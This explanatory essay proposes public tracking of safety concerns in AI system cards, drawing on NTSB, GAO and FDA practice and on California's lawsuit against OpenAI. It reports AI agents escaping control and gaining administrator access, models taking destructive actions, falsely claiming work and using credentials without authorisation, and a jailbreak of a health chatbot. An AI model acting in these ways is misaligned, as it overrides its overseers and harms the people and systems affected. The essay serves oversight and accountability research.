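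As of December 2026, the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first test of SB 53, doesn't seem to have had any public result. California has gone much further over the Hugging Face attack. It subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, as part of what the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) calls a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, and sued the company on 16 November.

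The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws don't require catastrophic harm, and they allow stronger remedies than a $1 million penalty. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones the state considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so a violation of SB 53 could still support the state's case.

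The complaint shows how little a subpoena can produce at first. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some incidents in general terms. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If this is accurate, an investigator with legal powers had received almost none of the five kinds of record after about seven weeks. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found.

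According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office about the 80 or more losses of control during the investigation. Each could have its own row in a table of concerns, but the public knows about only a fraction of them. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes in the weeks before July.

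A lawsuit should give California access to discovery, the stage in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The state's lawyers could ask for the risk register, the test logs, any waiver for the unmonitored tests, and the records of an internal committee that reviews each model's safety. OpenAI agreed to have such a committee when the Attorney General cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

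Discovery is slow, and much of what it produces may stay sealed. More than a year after the Raine family sued, the public still can't read the full chat logs. A settlement could also end the California case before the most useful documents come out. That might be good for safety if OpenAI agreed to regular outside checks, but it would leave the history of those 80 incidents largely unknown.

Other investigations are at an earlier stage. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. It also reports that 15 states, led by Iowa, have asked OpenAI for information about the attack. None of this means that a lab has broken the law.

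Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and its attorney general later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would have to let a third party check its work while it develops a model, which SB 53 doesn't require.

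## What would make a safety report's follow-through checkable?

If labs published and updated the status of each concern they document, outsiders could learn what became of it without a subpoena. Several US agencies already do this for problems they find in other organisations' work, and their records suggest what a system card would need to include.

### How US agencies track problems to closure

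The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators. It can't order anyone to make them, but it gives each recommendation a permanent number and a public status, defined in its *Status Explanation*. While a recommendation is open, the NTSB rates the recipient's response as acceptable or unacceptable, and it can call a response unacceptable just because the recipient is too slow. Once a recommendation is closed, its status lets readers check whether it was closed for some reason other than the problem being solved. The NTSB can close a recommendation as unacceptable if the recipient refuses and further argument seems pointless. If the recipient convinces the board that the change wouldn't work or would cause other problems, the status becomes "Closed—Reconsidered".

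NTSB staff assess each response to a recommendation, and the board members approve its status. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page describes a seaplane crash in Washington state in September 2022, which killed all ten people on board after a missing lock ring let part of the tail controls come apart. The NTSB closed recommendation A-23-6 in April 2026, after the manufacturer rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle that part. This is good evidence that the manufacturer acted, but it doesn't show that mechanics follow the new manual.

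By 30 September 2025 the NTSB had closed 82% of its more than 15,600 recommendations as acceptable, and 1,143 were still open, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. The closest figure to a count of overdue items is in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, which shows that Department of Transportation agencies and the Coast Guard had 197 open recommendations with unacceptable responses at the end of 2025. The annual report gives 113 acceptable and 12 unacceptable closures for that year, whereas the website gives 67 and 9, so readers evidently need to know the counting rule as well as the total.

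A public status doesn't guarantee action either. The NTSB issued 50 recommendations in its final report on the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, DC, which killed 67 people. Six months after the report, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

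The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes the share of its past recommendations that agencies have implemented. In fiscal 2025 this was 77%, against a target of 80%, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. GAO also tries to measure the results. In 2021 it told the Small Business Administration to improve its fraud checks in a pandemic loan programme, and in July 2025 it found that the new checks had saved $16.6 billion. A measured saving is closer to the evidence needed to close a recommendation than a revised manual is, though GAO's estimates of savings often come from the agency that made the change.

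The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracks the studies that companies are required, or have promised, to carry out after it approves a drug. A lab that releases a model with questions still open is in a similar position. The company reports its progress every year, but a study counts as "fulfilled" only when the FDA has reviewed the final report and agrees that it meets the obligation. The FDA judges whether a study is "delayed" against the original schedule, so a company can't remove that label by negotiating a later date. A study can count as fulfilled even if it finds that the drug is harmful. OpenAI's research with MIT on emotional reliance would have counted as fulfilled in March 2025, months before the company changed the model.

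In all of these systems, one body has to fix the problem and a different body closes the item. A lab that tracked its own concerns would do both, so its records would need stricter rules on evidence.

### What an entry in a system card would contain

Each concern would need an identifier, an owner, a decision and the reason for it, a deadline, evidence for closing it, and a status that the lab updates in its next card. The table shows an entry for an invented concern about an invented model, Heron 2.

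| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | EX-2026-014, opened 3 June 2026 |
| Concern | When users ask only for a draft email, Heron 2 sends it in 90 of 5,000 test tasks (1.8%). Heron 1 did so in 0.6%. |
| Owner | Head of agent safety |
| Decision and reason | Release with a confirmation step before sending, which blocked all 90 emails in a replay. Reconsider if customers can turn the step off. |
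| Deadline | 1 December 2026, or the release of Heron 3 if earlier |
| Closing evidence required | Without the confirmation step, a rate of at most 0.5% on the same tasks and on 1,000 new ones written by an outside tester |
| Status in the Heron 3 card, 20 November 2026 | Open. Heron 3 sent the email in 20 of the 5,000 old tasks (0.4%) and 11 of the 1,000 new ones (1.1%). |

The lab could have closed this entry if it had repeated only its own test. The result on the new tasks suggests Heron 3 learned to handle the familiar examples better than the general problem. With 11 failures in 1,000, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.6% to 2.0%, so chance is unlikely to explain why the model missed the target.

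The identifier should be attached to the concern rather than the model, because an entry tied to a model could disappear when the lab renames a product or cancels a release. Naming a role as the owner protects individual employees and keeps it clear who is responsible for the entry after someone leaves. The entry should also state the condition under which the lab would reconsider its decision.

The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, accepts a plan from the recipient of a recommendation only if it includes a written timetable. It treats 270 days of silence as an unacceptable response. A lab could similarly mark an entry "overdue" automatically when its deadline passes. Every open entry would also have to appear in the next card, even if the lab had nothing new to report. These rules would make silence much easier to interpret.

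A list like this for OpenAI's June warning about Sol would have had separate entries for destructive actions, false claims about work, and unauthorised use of credentials. In September, OpenAI might have closed the first two for ordinary coding work if it had set its pass marks beforehand, but the entry on credentials would have stayed open.

### Would existing proposals have helped?

Researchers have proposed parts of such a system for AI, although their work isn't always about follow-through. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers the field from planning to mitigation, but leaves out monitoring, recording and reporting to keep the scope manageable.

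*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest proposal to a public tracker, the Hazard-Aware System Card. The card is based on the way software companies handle security flaws, which get public numbers, known as CVE IDs, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. An AI hazard would get a similar number, such as ASH-2025-0142. The card would list known hazards and their safeguards, and the lab would update it with every version of the system. Software could also read the card and block a release if a hazard had no mitigation status.

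Ideally, a central body would assign the numbers. Until one exists, Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each developer assign its own, which they acknowledge could cause overlapping numbers and confusion. In their example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by mentioning celebrity wellness trends. The developer strengthens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes a new card with the hazard's number. The sample changelog lists what changed but not how often the trick worked before and after, and it links to an internal incident report. An entry like this could leave readers with only the lab's word that the fix worked.

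This kind of card would have helped most with emotional reliance on GPT-4o. OpenAI's record of that concern is spread over system cards, research papers and blog posts, and the company released several updates to the model without a new card. A single number for the concern would have connected these documents, and a card for each version would have shown that the concern was still open in April 2025. But the card would probably have left out the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, because it is written for people who use a system and one of the models involved was unreleased.

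A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A test result alone isn't enough. If a model failed every hacking test, for example, the lab also has to argue that the tests would have revealed hacking ability if the model had it.

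A safety case would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disclosed that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy, but readers had to work out how much depended on that. A safety case would have presented the claim that the model lacked autonomy as a premise of the decision to do without certain safeguards, with the weak evidence for it directly underneath. Similarly, OpenAI's argument about Astra relied heavily on the model being well behaved. In a safety case, the UK institute's finding that the model attacked targets outside its task would have counted directly against that premise.

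Safety cases can also be too narrow. Feakins and colleagues complain that most versions for AI cover only the decision to deploy, while engineers in other industries maintain the argument from early design until they retire the system. They point out that an aircraft engine's safety comes from decisions made throughout its development, not from the absence of crashes during tests. A safety case written for the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered little about OpenAI's own hacking tests. One that included training and internal testing would have had to address the question that mattered in July, which was how OpenAI would notice an escape.

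Even a good safety case can't replace a list of concerns, because a lab could argue convincingly that a model's overall risk is acceptable without saying what happened to a small problem from the previous card. A safety case can also become "paper safety", an argument written to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who believes developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. That seems right in principle, but a lab in a hurry could easily write the safety case without gathering evidence along the way.

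The third proposal, from Zhu, is a legal duty to list every material change to a safety framework. Neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice requires developers to identify each change. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, but readers still have to work out which edits matter and whether they weaken a promise. The Midas Project already logs AI companies' policy edits, including unannounced ones, but it can't know the companies' reasons for them.

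Readers could have learned from a list of changes that Anthropic had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities needing investigation. But a list of changes wouldn't have settled what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the wording hadn't changed. OpenAI explained what it meant by that wording only when it needed to rely on the explanation. The duty should therefore also require a lab to publish its reading of an ambiguous rule before using that reading to release a model.

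The same duty would be useful for system cards. OpenAI lengthened its cyber test in February 2026, so readers could mistake GPT-5.3-Codex's score for a slight decline. A list of changed tests, with results for GPT-5.3-Codex and the earlier model on the scenarios they shared, would have prevented this.

### How could a lab game the record?

Once people judge labs by the share of concerns they close, labs will have a reason to inflate it, and the simplest way is to add trivial concerns. A lab that closes three of ten serious concerns has a rate of 30%. If it adds 20 minor ones and closes them all, the rate rises to 23/30, or 77%, even though it has still closed only three of the serious ones.

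A lab should rate each concern's severity when it opens the entry, and report the follow-through rate for serious concerns separately. GAO does something similar. It picks out priority recommendations and writes to agency heads about them, and it sent 31 such letters in fiscal 2025. A lab could rate an awkward problem as minor, so an outsider would need to check a sample of the ratings. The rate for serious concerns will also fluctuate when a report has only a few of them.

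A lab could also word a concern so loosely that its follow-up can't fail. Almost any research would have satisfied OpenAI's 2024 promise to "further study" emotional reliance, though the loose wording probably wasn't deliberate. Writing down a test and a pass mark in advance makes failure possible. But some harms are hard to measure, and a fixed number can encourage a lab to train for the test. New tasks from an outside tester reduce that problem but take time and money. Where nobody can yet measure the harm, the entry could set a date for producing a measure and stay open until the lab has used it.

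Redefinition is harder to spot because it often has a respectable reason. The share of GAO's recommendations that agencies had implemented rose from 70% in fiscal 2024 to 77% in fiscal 2025, when GAO extended the period it allows them from four years to five. GAO explained that problems now often involve several agencies and take longer to fix. If it followed its usual method of tracking the recommendations from a single year, both figures cover those it made in fiscal 2020, so the increase shows what agencies did with an extra year, not that they had become faster. Readers can allow for the change because GAO disclosed it next to the figure.

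A lab that changes a definition should report the result under both the old and new definitions in at least one card. If it merges one entry into another, it should keep the old number and have it refer to the new one. In some cases, the NTSB also judges whether the response to an old recommendation was acceptable before replacing the recommendation. Keeping old tests takes computing time, and we may learn little from them once every model passes. Keeping them for two consecutive cards would probably be enough for most tests.

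The most serious problem is that a lab can avoid bad entries by disclosing less. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because it writes the recommendations itself. Labs could partly copy that arrangement by letting outside testers open entries. Apollo's advice on an early version of Claude Opus 4, for example, would then have had a number and a status whether or not Anthropic mentioned it. An entry could also open automatically when a model passes a warning score or causes a security incident.

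These rules would have side effects. A lab might give testers less access, or set its warning scores so high that models rarely exceed them. Testers might open entries about matters the lab had already resolved, and staff would have to spend time answering them. A category like "Closed—Reconsidered" would be worth allowing for mistaken findings, provided the tester or another outsider agrees. An auditor with access to the lab's records could also look for concerns that never got an entry.

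### What should stay confidential?

Some details would make a published entry dangerous. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest publishing a system's design, its testing methods and a general description of its hazards, while sharing working attack prompts, filter settings and instructions for bypassing safeguards only through trusted channels. Labs would also need to withhold employees' names, users' conversations and details of unfixed flaws in other companies' software.

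A confidential concern can still have a public entry with its number, date, severity, deadline and status. For a jailbreak, the entry might read "method that gets round biological safeguards, high severity, due 1 March". This lets readers see whether the lab missed the deadline and gives an attacker little help. In rare cases, even the subject might reveal too much, and the lab could publish only how many such entries there are.

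A lab could publish a hash of the full text on the day it opens the entry, so that it couldn't later rewrite the hidden part without being detected. The lab should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, because otherwise somebody could test guesses about a short entry until one matched. An auditor could later compute the hash again from the full text. A match would show that the text hadn't changed, but not that it was accurate or complete.

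To check accuracy, auditors can start from closed entries, look for the repair ticket and test results, and repeat some of the tests. To check completeness, they have to start from repair tickets, incident reports and testers' messages, and confirm that each serious problem has an entry. The completeness check matters more for disclosure, because a lab can document every published entry perfectly and still leave out the worst concern. If a lab had left out one serious problem in ten, a random sample of 30 serious problems would include at least one omitted problem about 96% of the time. This works only if the sample comes from records the lab can't selectively withhold, and it can only find problems that somebody at the lab wrote down.

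The auditor could then publish a short statement without describing any of the flaws. For example, the auditor might report that seven of the lab's 12 confidential entries were closed and five were open, including one past its deadline, and that repeating the tests for three closures had confirmed two. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would know that one closure hadn't held up and could ask what the lab did about it.

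Confidentiality should also have an end date. A jailbreak that is dangerous to publish while customers use a model may be harmless after the lab has withdrawn the model, although some methods keep working on later models. The auditor could review each hidden entry once a year, and the lab would have to give a new reason for any it wanted to keep secret.
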